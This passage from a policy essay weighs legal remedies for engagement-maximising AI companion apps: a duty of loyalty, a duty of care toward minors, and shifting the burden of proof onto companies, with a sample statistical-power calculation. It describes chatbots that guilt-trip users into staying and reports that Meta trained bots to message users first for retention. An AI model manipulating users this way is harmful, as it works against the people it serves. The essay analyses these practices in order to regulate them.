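Cowen's objection is strong for hidden subscription terms in the United States, where the FTC can already use its deception test and ROSCA. It is weaker for the truthful app, which guilt-trips users without hiding any terms. But a right to leave a contract would do little for that app's users, because they can already leave. They would need a right to leave without pressure, and a public agency would have to enforce it, since hardly anyone would sue over ten lost minutes.

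Shafir (2015), a psychologist responding to Sunstein's earlier work, objects more generally that manipulation is an unavoidable part of human life, and that too much respect for autonomy leaves people vulnerable to those with worse intentions. Shafir therefore thinks the law should regulate only the most egregious and harmful manipulation, and that well-meaning people should be more willing to manipulate others for their own good. On this view, an app that made users feel guilty about staying up late might be admirable.

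This would bring the harm requirement back. It would also require knowing who is well-meaning, which is difficult when a company profits from the behaviour it encourages. Listing specific practices seems a better way to keep the right narrow, because it doesn't depend on proving harm or good intentions.

### A duty of loyalty

Under Marks's proposal to treat some AI companies as fiduciaries, a court would ask whose interests the app served and would not need to decide whether it got round anyone's judgement. The truthful app would probably fail this test, because its maker tuned it to keep users talking whether or not that was good for them.

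The best objection to requiring companies to act in their users' interests is that the companies would have to decide what those interests are. A widower who talks to an AI companion for three hours every evening might be avoiding his friends, or might be having the best part of his day. The company may feel entitled to steer him towards whatever it thinks is healthy. Benn and Lazar's worry about platforms that choose what is good for their users would apply here too.

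A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. The law could forbid companies from working against a wish the user has just expressed. The app would have to let the widower go when he said good night, without anyone having to decide how he should spend his evenings.

### A duty of care

A duty of care is defined without reference to manipulation. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to make chatbot companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would also have to run safety evaluations for minors and publish the results.

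The group points out that Character.AI, the subject of several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its technology will probably remain in use under licence. This is a good argument for prevention, because even a successful plaintiff may recover little from a bankrupt company, and another company may go on using the technology.

If the users were minors, the duty could cover Cases 3 and 4, and it would also apply to the funny app. It would probably not cover Case 1. A ban on manipulation would have almost the reverse coverage, and a legislature could reasonably want both.

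The strongest objection is that a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm could be as vague as the Arkansas law that a federal judge blocked. Required evaluations would be easier to defend if the statute described the tests, because companies would know how to comply. But requiring companies to publish the results would still compel speech, so the tests would have to produce facts rather than disputed conclusions about mental health.

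### Making the company prove it

Normally, a regulator or plaintiff loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A legislature could reverse this for engagement tactics. Once a regulator showed that an app used a tactic and that users stayed longer because of it, the company would have to show that the tactic was harmless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already does something similar when a company refuses to disclose evidence.

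The argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the company has the reward signals, the test results and the users, while outsiders often depend on leaks. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first in order to improve "re-engagement and user retention". At present, a company that never studies its heaviest users deprives its opponents of evidence, but if it had to carry the burden of proof, it would have a reason to study them.

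The main objection is that small companies could not meet the burden even if their products were safe. Take a start-up with 20,000 users, which removes guilt trips for half of them and compares the two groups. If 2% of users would become depressed anyway, the rule of thumb used earlier gives the smallest increase that the start-up could reliably detect:

$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0056$$

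This is an increase from 2% to about 2.6%. The start-up could not rule out an increase to 2.2%, even if its guilt trips had no effect. A company with a million users could run a large enough test. The rule would therefore be close to a ban for small companies, while large ones could get permission.

Reversing the burden of proof may not matter much for guilt trips, because a start-up loses little by removing them. It would matter a great deal for humour or memory, which many users value and which no small company could prove harmless. If a legislature does reverse the burden, it should therefore do so only for a short list of tactics that few users would miss.
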